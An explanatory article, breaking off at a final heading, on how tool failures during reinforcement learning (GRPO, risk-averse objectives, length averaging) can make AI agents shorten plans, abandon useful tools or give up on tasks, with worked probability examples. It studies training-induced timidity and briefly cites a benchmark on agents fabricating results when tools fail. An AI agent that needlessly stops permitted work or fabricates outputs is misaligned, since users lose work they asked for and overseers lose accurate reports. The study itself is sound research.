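# How unreliable tools during training affect the caution and persistence of AI agents

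## How tool failures enter an agent's training

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by alternating between writing text and calling tools, such as a search engine, a program that runs code or a database. Developers train agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. During these attempts, tools sometimes fail because a server times out, a service refuses a request, or a query that worked a minute ago returns nothing. An attempt that goes wrong because a server was down usually gets the same score as one that goes wrong because the agent made a bad decision.

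An agent that encounters enough broken tools in training might learn to be timid. It might make fewer calls, stop while further calls could still help, or abandon a tool altogether, and it might keep those habits once the tools work again. It might also learn to retry. A handful of experiments on language-model agents since 2025 bear on this question. Biologists have studied a similar one for much longer, looking at how birds, rats, bees and ants behave when a food source is unreliable.

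### One attempt, from task to reward

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system on which Amazon trains coding agents. An attempt starts with a description of a software problem and a copy of the code that contains it, placed in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and running processes. The model writes some text, perhaps reasoning about where the bug is, and then issues a tool call, such as a command that searches the files. The sandbox runs the command, and the output is added to what the model reads before its next step. This repeats, through edits and test runs, until the agent stops. The training program then extracts the agent's changes, applies them to the code in a second sandbox and runs a set of tests, which produce the reward.

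A research agent goes through the same loop with other tools. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a web-research agent from Alibaba that uses search, page visits, a Python interpreter, Google Scholar and a file reader. The agent's reward is 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. A trajectory is the full record of an attempt, including the tool calls, their outputs and the final answer.

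Both systems give a single reward at the end, which doesn't show which step caused a failure. Trainers also update the model only on text that the model wrote. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report on a model for coding and other agent work, and *ClawGym II* (Song, Bai and colleagues, 2026) both describe excluding tool outputs from the update calculation. When a tool call returns an error, training therefore acts on the agent's decision to make the call and on what it did next, but not on the error message itself.

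### GRPO with one timeout in the group

A common way to turn that single number into a change in the model is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics problems. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the method compares each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

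The standard deviation measures how far rewards in the group typically lie from their mean. A positive advantage means that the attempt scored above its group's average, and training makes its text more likely. A negative advantage has the opposite effect. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in the attempt receives the same advantage, so a good opening move in a failed attempt becomes less likely along with the rest of the text.

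Suppose an agent attempts a question that needs a web search in a group of eight attempts, the group size that Song and colleagues use. With working tools, five attempts would be correct and three wrong. If the search tool times out in one of those five, the agent answers without the page it needed and gets the answer wrong.

| | All tools work | One attempt hit by a timeout |
|---|---|---|
| Correct attempts | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
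| Group mean | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| Group standard deviation | 0.48 | 0.5 |
| Advantage of the four unaffected correct attempts | +0.77 | +1.00 |
| Advantage of the attempt with the timeout | +0.77 | −1.00 |
| Advantage of the three wrong attempts | −1.29 | −1.00 |

(The standard deviation here divides by the number of attempts. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a related training method, points out that conventions differ; dividing by seven would shrink these advantages by about 6%.)

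The unlucky attempt's advantage falls from +0.77 to −1.00. Training now makes its sensible plan and well-chosen query less likely, along with the call that timed out. The three attempts that failed through their own errors are penalized less than they should be.

Tool failures cause more trouble as the agent gets better. Suppose all eight attempts at a task would have succeeded. Without a tool failure, the rewards are identical, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing, which is fine because it can already do the task. If one attempt times out, the mean reward becomes 0.875 and the standard deviation 0.33, so that attempt receives an advantage of −2.65 and each of the other seven +0.38. Everything the model learns from that group comes from the timeout. Some trainers don't divide by the standard deviation. *GLM-5* gives a formula that only subtracts the mean, which would give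 the timed-out attempt a smaller penalty of −0.875.

A search tool can only time out on attempts that search, so the damage from its timeouts can't be expected to average out over the many groups in a training run. Most of it would if timeouts were equally likely whatever the agent did.

### How often tools fail, and in what ways

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, 2026) describes how training of an earlier version of the team's coding agent kept crashing or improving only slowly. The team put considerable effort into adjusting the learning algorithm before it looked at the sandboxes. In a sample of early attempts, roughly 16% contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox. Timeouts, which the team traced to overfull disks, invalidated 6–7% of attempts. Separate bugs corrupted the grading of 6–7% of samples and in effect flipped their rewards. Repairs brought the overall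 error rate below 2%.

That is one team's experience with sandboxes it controlled, and live services can be harder to train on. *DeepTravel* (2025) trained a travel-planning agent both on real travel services and on a simulated copy of them. It found that tool calls were less accurate on the real services, where the agent's reward showed no clear improvement.

A retry can overcome a transient tool failure, but a persistent one lasts for the whole attempt at the task, so the agent does better to switch tools or give up. Error messages often don't show which kind of failure has occurred. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests agents under faulty conditions, replaces the result of the agent's first tool call with one of six fixed errors and gives credit if the agent then makes the correct call. One of the six errors reports that the credentials are invalid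 or expired. The benchmark treats this error as transient, but in most real systems a second call with the same credentials would also fail, so it would be reasonable for an agent to stop there.

Failures can also be announced or silent, and silent failures look like success. The sandbox in *UnifiedPlayers* (2026) announces them clearly, since it kills any Python code that runs for more than ten seconds and returns the exit status to the agent. (Such a timeout is a tool failure if the machine was overloaded, but not if the agent wrote an endless loop.) By contrast, one build of the Amazon software could report that a failed command had succeeded, and Yan and colleagues could not establish how often it had done so. In *AgentNoiseBench*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sorted the tool problems they found in logs of real use into execution failures, which reliably come with a warning, and outputs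 that were incomplete, erroneous, misleading or padded with irrelevant material, which may come without one.

Finally, some failures affect individual calls and others affect the whole attempt. If each call can fail independently, an attempt with ten calls has ten chances of hitting a failure. A sandbox that never starts, or a grader that misjudges the result, does the same harm whether the attempt has one call or fifty. Yan and colleagues graded 500 reference solutions under different execution conditions, with no agent involved, and the verdicts on 15 of them changed with the conditions. The distinction is not always clear. For example, the KwaiKAT Team describes a single sandbox fault that emptied the tool outputs of about forty subsequent steps.

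Zhou and colleagues link the faults in their benchmark to published evidence, mostly bug reports from widely used agent software. Five of those reports show how the distinctions combine. Classifying them this way is a matter of judgement, because the benchmark groups faults by the part of the agent's loop they disturb.

| Documented fault | Announced? | Can a retry help? | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
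| LangChain, a framework for building agents, sets no time limit on requests by default, so an agent can wait forever | Silent | No, the agent never gets to retry | Whole attempt |
| OpenAI endpoints differ, without documentation, in when they refuse requests as too frequent | Announced | Yes, after a pause | Per call |
| A request lacks its authorisation header, and the service's refusal stays hidden | Silent | No | Every call to that service |
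| Ollama, a program for running models locally, returns malformed data and the tool call disappears | Silent | Possibly | Per call |
| A misleading description of a filter leads a database tool to return all records instead of the matching ones | Silent | No | Every filtered query |

Developers try to keep such failures out of training. The software around the Tongyi agent stores earlier results, retries failed calls and switches to a backup search service, mostly before the agent sees a problem. *GLM-5* also excludes attempts that failed because the environment collapsed. If more than half the attempts in a group remain valid, the trainer fills the gaps with repeats of them; otherwise it drops the group. Song and colleagues likewise discard attempts that hit explicit sandbox errors. In the worked example, this would remove the −1.00. But a filter can remove only the failures it detects,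 so silent ones are still scored as the agent's mistakes. Some researchers deliberately inject failures at a known rate, as in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) and *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026).

### Four reasons to make fewer calls

In biology and decision theory, risk means the variability of outcomes around their average, not danger, so an agent that avoids an unreliable tool is not necessarily risk-averse in this sense. Suppose one search engine returns five useful pages every time, and another returns either ten or none with equal chance. Both average five, but a risk-averse agent prefers the first and a risk-prone agent the second.

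A third engine might return five pages when it works but time out on a fifth of its calls, for an average of four. Its results are more variable than the first engine's and worse on average, so an agent can avoid it without being risk-averse. Most real tool failures also lower the average and raise the variability.

So there are at least four different reasons why training with unreliable tools might leave an agent making fewer calls:

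1. Shorter plans really do earn more. If every call can fail and one failure can sink the attempt, a plan with two calls will succeed more often than an otherwise equal plan with six, and an agent that maximises average reward should learn to prefer it.
2. The training objective penalises variance. The formula might mark down a plan with erratic results even when its average reward matches that of a steadier plan, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation is the obvious suspect.
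3. The learner stops sampling after bad luck. A few early timeouts make the agent less likely to try a tool, and once it has stopped trying, no later success can correct the low estimate, a bias that researchers call the hot stove effect.
4. Training scores unfinished attempts as wrong. An attempt that reaches a limit on turns or length before it gives an answer earns nothing, so long attempts lose out for being long, and retries after a tool failure bring the limit closer.

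A falling number of tool calls is consistent with all four explanations. It is also consistent with a harmless one, that the agent has learned to find the answer in fewer steps.

The number of calls is a poor measure even of caution, because it includes failed calls. Suppose an agent's plan needs four successful calls, a fifth of calls fail, and the agent retries until each one works. It will make five calls on average. If training then cuts the plan to three successful calls, the average drops to 3.75. That is close to the four calls the original plan would take with perfect tools, even though the agent now gathers a quarter less information.

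Distinguishing between these explanations requires an intervention. If shorter plans get more reward, making the agent call tools more often at the same failure rate should lower its average reward. If the objective penalises variance, the agent should use a tool less when an experimenter makes its results more erratic without changing their average. If the agent gave up on a useful tool after bad luck, forcing it to use the tool for a while should lead it to choose the tool again. If the length limit is responsible, leaving unfinished attempts out of the update should restore the calls even if the tools still fail as often. The Tongyi team already leaves out some attempts that ran over the length limit, because including all the failed ones made training unstable. The number of calls in that system would differ from the number in a system that scores such attempts as zero, even if the tools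 behaved identically in both.

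## When a shorter plan earns more because calls fail

Simple probability shows how unreliable tools have to be before a shorter plan earns more. Suppose a plan of n calls would succeed with probability s if the tools always worked. Now let each call fail with probability f, independently of the others, and let any failure ruin the attempt. The plan succeeds only if all n calls go through:

probability of success = s(1 − f)^n

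If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, this is also the plan's average reward.

Suppose an agent can approach a research question in two ways. With a 3-call plan, it reads a couple of pages and gets the answer right half the time (s = 0.5). With a 12-call plan, it also checks what it finds against other sources and is right 80% of the time (s = 0.8).

| Fatal failures per call | 3-call plan | 12-call plan |
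|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2% | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| 5.1% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The 12-call plan has nine extra chances to fail, and at a failure rate of 5.1% per call, that added risk cancels the benefit of its better research. Above that rate, a learner that maximises average reward should switch to the three-call plan. The calculation doesn't involve variance.

The same reasoning applies in the middle of an attempt. Suppose the agent already has an answer with a 60% chance of being right, and its next call has a 10% chance of ruining the attempt. It should make the call only if a successful result would raise the chance of being right above about 67%, since 0.9 × 0.67 is about 0.6. With perfect tools, any improvement would justify the call.

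The case for a shorter plan depends heavily on the assumption that a failure ruins the attempt. A search that times out usually leaves the agent with everything it had already found. If the agent can still give its 60% answer, the only downside of another search is the turns it uses, so the agent should search again however often the search engine fails. The failures that ruin attempts are calls that hang forever, commands that crash the sandbox, and wrong data that the agent believes. So f is the rate of these fatal failures, which can be well below the rate of errors in a tool's log.

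### What a single retry does

Suppose the agent can repeat each failed call once, and the second try is independent of the first. A call is now fatal only if both tries fail, which happens with probability f². At f = 10%, the fatal rate drops to 1%, and the 12-call plan again earns more than the 3-call plan, 0.71 to 0.49, even though the tool is as unreliable as before. With one retry per call, the 3-call plan doesn't earn as much as the 12-call plan until about 23% of individual tries fail.

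Whether unreliable tools favour short plans therefore depends on whether the agent already retries. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed about 7,000 attempts by 22 models at 108 tool-use tasks, and found that agents called the same failed tool again after roughly 47% of errors. If an agent in the worked example retried 47% of its failures, its fatal rate would be 5.8% and the 3-call plan would still earn slightly more, 0.42 compared with 0.39. Lee's figure covers errors of every kind, including some that no retry could fix. The retry rate was about the same in successful and failed attempts, which suggests that agents retry more out of habit than by judging which errors are worth retrying.

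Retries can duplicate actions and use up time. A search can be repeated safely, but a request to message a customer may have gone through even though the confirmation never arrived, so a retry could send the message twice. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested software that checks the state of the outside system before it allows a retry, and found that this substantially reduced duplicate actions. *ChromaFlow* (2026), a study of a tool-using agent, argues that accumulated timeouts can push an agent towards a hurried final answer. This early stopping would happen within a single attempt and involve no learning.

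A second try might also go worse because the agent can still see the first. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) models an agent whose failed attempt at a whole task stays in its context and raises its error rate on the next attempt. One coding agent solved 76.1% of its problems on the first try. If its tries were independent, it would solve 98.6% within three, but its developer reported 81.2%. Yang's model reproduces the 81.2% because Yang used that figure to set one of the model's parameters. The gap would also appear if some problems were too hard for the agent, which is how Yang explains similar gaps in two agents that started afresh each time.

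### Crashes that have nothing to do with the plan

Now suppose that a share c of attempts crash regardless of what the agent does, because the sandbox never starts. This multiplies both plans' chances of success by (1 − c). If c is 16%, the 12-call plan falls from 0.80 to 0.67 and the 3-call plan from 0.50 to 0.42. The 12-call plan is still 1.6 times as likely to succeed, as it would be for any c below 100%.

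A grader that reverses its verdict at random does not add to the advantage of short plans. If it reverses the verdict with probability g, a plan with true success rate p earns g + (1 − 2g)p on average, which still rises with p as long as g is below one half. Grading bugs like the KwaiKAT Team's would make learning noisier without pushing the agent towards fewer calls, provided they affected long and short attempts equally.

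If a sandbox crashes at random moments, longer attempts are more likely to be hit by a crash. When every call takes equally long, a 12-call attempt is exposed for four times as long as a 3-call one, so the risk of a crash grows with the number of calls, just as the risk of a call failure does.

For a learner that maximises average reward, then, tool failures favour shorter plans only if each extra call adds to the risk of failure and nothing repairs the failures. An experimenter could test this. With retries off, raising the failure rate per call should shorten plans once the rate is high enough. Turning retries on at the same failure rate should lengthen plans again, and making more sandboxes fail to start should not change their length. If an agent made fewer calls because more of its sandboxes failed to start, the explanation would have to be something other than maximising average reward.

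### Half-lives of agents

The factor (1 − f)^n describes a constant hazard, where an attempt that has survived so far always has the same chance of failing at the next call. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that agents' success on long tasks follows the same law, with length measured by the time a human would need. Doubling a task's length would then square the chance of success, and each agent would have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks, any one of which can make the whole task fail, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. In the tool-failure example, a fatal rate of 10% per call gives a half-life of between six and seven calls, and a rate of 2% gives about 34.

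Ord worked from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a study by the research organisation METR. Under a constant hazard, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time should be about a third of its half-life. In METR's measurements, it was between a quarter and a sixth. Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a re-analysis of METR's data suggested that every model's hazard fell as tasks went on. If so, the later calls in a long plan would be safer than the early ones, and an agent would gain less by cutting them.

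A curve of success against task length can't establish that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a mix of tasks with different constant hazards, or failure rates per step, can produce the same declining curve. Ord's first paper had raised this possibility in a footnote. Suppose an agent fails 1% of steps on half its tasks and 20% of steps on the other half. Across all its attempts, 10.5% fail at the first step. Of those that survive ten steps, only 3% fail at the eleventh, because few attempts at the hard tasks are left, even though the failure rate on each task hasn't changed. A training log that pooled reliable and unreliable tools would show the same false improvement.

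Zhao also ran a controlled experiment, using chains of arithmetic in which a 24-step problem was the first half of a 48-step one. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole problem, and in 573 of 800 when another 24 followed. A second model showed a larger drop on longer chains. For Qwen3-8B, most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. The experiment used no tools, so the errors were the models' own. But tool outputs also lengthen what an agent has to read. If they have a similar effect, a long plan would have a higher error rate per step as well as more steps.

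In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine older models on tool use. One task was to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. GPT-4o-mini always succeeded on chains of two and four links, but succeeded on only 20% of chains of eight and 7% of chains of sixteen. A constant chance of failure at each step can't produce a perfect score at four links and 20% at eight. Even so, assuming a constant chance described the results better than the alternatives in 28 of the study's 36 combinations of model and task.

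Mittal found that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long attempts to 0.44 in the last third. This doesn't establish Mittal's claim that the hazard rises within an attempt, because Mittal also found that agents rarely recover from their first error. Without recovery, accuracy falls over an attempt even if the chance of a first error stays constant. Lee provides better evidence that errors are not independent. When an agent called a tool that most successful attempts at the task didn't use, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be to such a tool too.

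A bigger obstacle to applying these results to an agent's choice of plan is that Ord, Zhao and Mittal all compare longer tasks with shorter ones, whereas the 3-call and 12-call plans are two ways of doing the same task. An agent might fail more often on long tasks and still do best by making many calls on each of them. To find out, an experimenter would have to hold the task fixed and vary the number of calls.

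### When failures come in clusters

The retry calculation assumed that the second try's outcome was independent of the first's, which is often untrue of real failures. The Amazon Builders' Library guide *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* recommends retries where failures are rare or short-lived. It warns that when overload is the cause, retries add to the load and can delay recovery, so clients should wait longer between tries and randomise the wait.

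Overload is common. The monitoring company Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* (2026) found that 5% of its customers' calls to language models returned an error in February 2026, and that 60% of those errors came from exceeding a rate limit. Outages last much longer than the gap before an immediate retry. Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) counted 104 outages of OpenAI's API between February 2021 and August 2024, averaging 76 minutes, in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*. Three quarters were partial, so some requests would still have got through. Both sources describe calls to models, and search engines or databases may fail differently.

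If a failed call's retry also fails with probability r, the fatal rate per call is f × r. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), a benchmark that injects faults into an agent's tools, sets the chance that a retry succeeds at 50% after a timeout and zero after a permission error. These rates are design choices, not measurements, but they show how quickly retries can stop helping. With f at 10% and r at 50%, the fatal rate is 5%, and the two plans in the worked example are nearly tied at 0.43.

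That calculation ties each failure to one particular call, such as a request for a page on a slow server. If the search service goes down, the agent's other searches fail too. This makes retries less useful, but it also concentrates the failures in fewer attempts at the task and leaves the rest unaffected. The next table varies how long failures last while keeping the average failure rate at 10%. After a failed call, the next call (a retry or a new query) fails with the probability in the first column. Failures after a working call become rarer to keep the average the same.

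| Chance that the next call also fails | 3 calls, no retry | 12 calls, no retry | 3 calls, one retry each | 12 calls, one retry each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent failures) | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| 90% | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 100% (down for the whole attempt) | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.72 |

When failures are independent, retries add 0.48 to the 12-call plan's chance of success. When 90% of failures carry over to the next call, they add between 0.01 and 0.02. By then, however, the 12-call plan wins without them, because a long outage acts like a sandbox that never starts and ruins short and long attempts almost equally. So the objection is right about retries, but clustering also removes much of the reason to shorten. (In GRPO, an outage that ruins every attempt in a group teaches nothing.)

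Rate limits are an exception. They produce clusters of failures, but an agent that makes many calls uses up its quota sooner, so long plans partly cause these failures.

### If the tools work better after training

An agent that settles on three calls because 10% of calls were fatal in training has learned the right plan length for that environment. If only 2% are fatal in deployment, it will succeed 47% of the time, whereas twelve calls would have given 63%. The opposite mismatch does nearly as much harm. An agent trained on perfect tools would choose twelve calls and, at a fatal rate of 10%, succeed 23% of the time instead of 36%. A short plan is a fault only if the tools the agent will actually use are reliable enough for a longer plan to succeed more often. A developer who trains with more failures than users will ever meet therefore lowers the agent's success rate in exchange for robustness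 it doesn't need.

This makes a clean test, in which no failures are injected, harder to interpret. The agent with the 3-call plan would score 0.50 on it, and the agent with the 12-call plan would score 0.80. A learner that perfectly maximised its average reward in training would show the same drop, so the drop does not by itself show that training damaged the agent.

There is also no single deployment failure rate to train for. Datadog's error rate fell from 5% in February 2026 to 2% in March. If those errors had been fatal tool failures, the two plans would have been nearly tied in February, and the 12-call plan would have led by 0.16 in March.

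Ideally, the agent would judge how reliable its tools currently are and plan accordingly. It can't do that from fatal failures, because the first one ends the attempt. A timeout followed by a successful retry does give it some evidence while it can still change the plan. An agent that gets no such signals has to pick one plan for all conditions, and the best choice depends on how the failure rate varies as well as on its average. If the fatal rate is 2% in half of its training attempts and 10% in the other half, the twelve-call plan earns an average of 0.43 and the three-call plan earns 0.42. At a steady 6%, which is the same average rate, the three-call plan earns more, with 0.42 compared to 0.38.

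Further training with reliable tools should bring the 12-call plan back, unless the hot stove effect has stopped the agent from ever trying it.

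## Whether the training objective penalises variance

Training that maximises average reward does not favour a steady plan over an erratic one with the same average. In risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, the objective also depends on the spread of rewards. If an agent's training objective penalised spread, the agent could learn to avoid calling unreliable tools even when calling them would raise its average reward.

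### Formulas that mark down an erratic plan

Suppose an agent writes a report, and its reward is the share of the user's questions that the report answers correctly. A steady plan always answers half the questions and earns 0.5. A variable plan answers all of them 60% of the time and none the other 40%, when a crucial tool fails. The variable plan has the higher average reward, 0.6.

Howard and Matheson (1972), in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, studied how to maximise a certain equivalent, the guaranteed reward that a decision-maker would value as much as an uncertain one. With exponential utility, the certain equivalent of a reward R is

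value = (1/β) log E[e^(βR)]

where E means the average over attempts. A negative β makes the learner risk-averse and a positive β makes it risk-prone. When β is close to zero, the value is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance.

A more direct approach subtracts the variance, with a weight λ:

value = E[R] − λ Var(R)

A drawback of penalising variance is that unexpectedly good results count against a plan as much as unexpectedly bad ones, as Mahajan and Seymour (2026) point out in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*.

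Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, avoids that problem by averaging only the worst share α of outcomes. Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, give a definition that also works when many outcomes are tied:

value = the maximum over η of { η − (1/α) E[max(η − R, 0)] }

The best value of η is the cut-off between the worst fraction α of outcomes and the rest. In Mahajan and Seymour's model of mice exploring an unfamiliar object, varying α and the mice's prior beliefs about danger reproduces the range of behaviour from brave to timid.

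Neuneier and Mihatsch (1998), in *Risk Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, changed the learning rule instead. Their learner estimates how much reward each action will lead to. After every step it computes a surprise, which is how much better or worse things now look than it had estimated. It then multiplies good surprises by 1 − κ and bad ones by 1 + κ, with κ between −1 and 1. At κ = 0.5, a bad surprise moves the estimate three times as far as a good one of the same size.

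| Objective | Steady plan | Variable plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Exponential utility, β = −2 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Mean minus variance, λ = 1 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| CVaR, worst half | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Weighted surprises, κ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

All four risk-averse objectives favour the steady plan, even though it earns less on average. Neuneier and Mihatsch studied risk aversion in a simulated stock market, where the price tended to rise but was more likely to crash the higher it got. As they raised κ, the learner bought shares in fewer and fewer situations. At κ = 0.9 it bought in only five, and a version that considered only the worst case never bought, because the price could always fall. An agent whose objective made it abandon a useful tool would behave similarly.

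### When reward is only 0 or 1

Many agents train on a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A plan that succeeds with probability p then has an average reward of p and a variance of p(1 − p). Two plans with the same average reward therefore have the same variance, so a risk-averse learner has no reason to prefer either one.

An erratic tool can still matter through its effect on p. Take the two search engines from earlier, one returning five useful pages every time and the other returning ten or none. The steady engine always succeeds if a question needs four pages and never succeeds if it needs six, while the erratic one succeeds half the time in both cases. An agent trying only to maximise p would use the steady engine for the first question and the erratic one for the second, so it would look risk-averse about pages in one case and risk-prone in the other.

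Exponential utility, mean minus variance and CVaR depend only on the probabilities of the possible total rewards. With 0-or-1 rewards, each becomes a function of p:

| Objective | Value of a plan | Can it prefer the plan that succeeds less often? |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential utility | (1/β) log(1 − p + pe^β) | No, for any β |
| CVaR | max(0, 1 − (1 − p)/α) | No, but it can produce ties at zero |
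| Mean minus variance | p − λp(1 − p) | Yes, if λ is above 1 |

With perfect tools, the 12-call plan succeeds 80% of the time and the 3-call plan 50%. Exponential utility ranks the longer plan higher even when aversion to risk is extreme. At β = −2, the 12-call plan has a value of 0.59 and the 3-call plan 0.28. At β = −10, which represents extreme risk aversion, the values fall to 0.16 and 0.07.

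A different problem with CVaR is that, if it averages the worst quarter of outcomes, it gives a value of zero to every plan that succeeds less than 75% of the time. With a 2% rate of fatal failures per call, the 12-call plan succeeds 63% of the time and the 3-call plan 47%, so CVaR gives both the same value, zero.

The standard CVaR method updates only on the worst attempts, and weights each by how far its reward falls below the cut-off. If all of those attempts scored zero, the cut-off is zero too, so every weight is zero and the agent doesn't learn. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) calls this failure "blindness to success" and proves that an agent is very unlikely to escape it. If the method uses the worst 5% of attempts, a quarter of all attempts tie for the lowest score and each batch contains 400 attempts, the chance of escaping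 within a million updates is below one in ten million.

Greenberg and colleagues also demonstrated the problem in a maze, where the short route to a goal worth 16 points passed a spot that was guarded in 20% of attempts. Meeting the guard lost the agent 32 points on average. The longer route was better by the CVaR measure, but the standard method never learned it. At one stage, 90% of its attempts reached neither the goal nor the guard, so they all had the same low score. Greenberg and colleagues got around this by maximising the average score first, then gradually narrowing the focus to the worst attempts. A tool-using agent in the same position would keep making the same number of calls rather than become timid.

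Training an agent to maximise its mean reward minus λ times the variance can make it timid. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, then at λ = 2 a plan that succeeds 40% of the time has a value of −0.08, while one that never succeeds has a value of 0 because its reward is always 0. The agent therefore learns to give up rather than try. This can't happen when λ is 1 or below.

Neuneier and Mihatsch's rule can also favour short plans, depending on when the learner detects failure. If the learner sees the outcome only at the end of an attempt, the rule at κ = 0.5 cuts the estimated odds of success to a third of their true value, which leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. But if the learner detects each fatal failure when it occurs, the same reduction applies at every call, and the 12-call plan loses its lead once 3.1% of calls are fatal, instead of 5.1%. GRPO can't have this effect because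 it doesn't estimate value step by step.

### What GRPO maximises

GRPO's division by the standard deviation looked like a possible way for variance to enter. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked out what the division does when rewards are 0 or 1. Without it, training moves the model in the direction that raises p fastest, in proportion to the gradient of p. GRPO divides that step by the standard deviation, which is √(p(1 − p)), and by the rules of calculus

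(gradient of p) / √(p(1 − p)) = gradient of 2 arcsin(√p)

So with large groups, GRPO in effect maximises 2 arcsin(√p). This function increases all the way from p = 0 to p = 1, which means that the plan more likely to succeed at a task still scores higher. Davis and Recht's formula for small groups also gives a function that always increases, so the division doesn't penalise variance in either case.

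The arcsine function does change how much each task counts. Its slope is 2 at a success rate of p = 0.5, but 10 at p = 0.99 or p = 0.01, so tasks that the agent nearly always solves or nearly always fails get extra weight. Davis and Recht say that the practical effects are hard to guess, and they see no reason to prefer the arcsine to p itself.

GRPO could train a model to stop making useful tool calls. Suppose a model must learn either to run an extra search on every task or on none. On the easy half of the tasks, the search lowers success from 99% to 94% because the tool sometimes crashes the attempt. On the other half, it raises success from 50% to 56%. The search improves average success by half a percentage point, but the arcsine function falls by 0.29 on the easy tasks and rises by only 0.12 on the others, so GRPO would train the model not to search.

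The reweighting is much milder in groups of eight. Davis and Recht's formula then gives a loss of 0.126 and a gain of 0.111, so training would still drop the search, but only just. The reweighting can also favour searching, because a search that raised success from 1% to 6% on very hard tasks would get extra weight too. A model that can tell easy tasks from hard ones doesn't need the same habit for both. An experimenter could check whether the reweighting matters by training on the same tasks with and without the division and comparing the number of tool calls.

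### Averaging over the length of an attempt

GRPO also divides the total loss for each attempt by the number of tokens in it. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that this reduces the penalty per token for long failures. If two failed attempts both have an advantage of −1, and one is 500 tokens long and the other 5,000, each token in the shorter one gets ten times the penalty. A decision to stop early and answer wrongly is therefore penalised more heavily than any one decision in a long, fruitless search. Among successful attempts, the division favours short ones, because each of their tokens gets a larger boost.

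Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on mathematics problems with GRPO and with a version that leaves out both divisions, called Dr. GRPO. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after reward gains had slowed. Dr. GRPO restrained that growth, and its wrong answers were substantially shorter. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions, the comparison doesn't show how much of the change came from the length term. Separately, *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler training method produced longer outputs when it learned from wrong answers as well as right ones.

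Liu and colleagues found the same averaging outside GRPO, in five open-source implementations of PPO, an older training method whose formula doesn't call for it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, still recommends their fix when responses grow longer but accuracy doesn't improve.

These experiments used only text, with no tools. In an agent, a fatal timeout turns a success into a failure, and length averaging then penalises each call less if the attempt was long, which discourages early stopping. But length averaging also favours short successes, which encourages stopping early. The net effect depends on how long the agent's successful and failed attempts are.

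### Partial credit and a price per call

Once reward can take more than two values, attitudes to risk matter again. For example, developers commonly deduct a little reward for every tool call to discourage waste. Suppose the deduction is 0.08 and the agent is considering one more call.

| What the call does to the chance of success | Gain in average reward, before the price | Gain under exponential utility, β = −2 |
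|---|---|---|
| Raises it from 10% to 20% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Raises it from 90% to 97% | 0.07 | 0.16 |

A learner that maximises average reward makes the first call and skips the second. A risk-averse learner skips the first and makes the second, because it will accept a sure loss of reward to make success nearly certain, much as people pay for insurance, but not to improve a slim chance. Risk aversion can therefore lead to more calls or fewer, and fewer becomes more likely when tools fail often.

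GRPO's division by the standard deviation also behaves differently with graded rewards, and in small groups it can favour the riskier plan. Suppose checking before acting always earns 0.95, while acting directly earns 1 nine times out of ten and −1 the tenth time, for an average of 0.80. In a group of eight attempts, four check and four act directly. About two thirds of the time, all the direct attempts succeed and the rewards differ by only 0.05, but the division still gives every attempt that checked an advantage of −1. When one direct attempt fails, its advantage is −2.64, but each attempt that checked gets only +0.34. Over all such groups, checking has an average advantage of −0.53, so training discourages it even though it earns more on average. Without the division, its average advantage would be +0.075.

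A harsher penalty hardly helps, because the standard deviation grows with it. If the penalty for the bad outcome were 10 instead of 1, checking would still average −0.52. An agent trained this way would use a tool more than its average reward justifies if the tool usually helps but occasionally causes a disaster. The problem disappears in very large groups, since nearly every group contains close to the expected proportion of bad outcomes.

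### Language models trained to avoid bad outcomes

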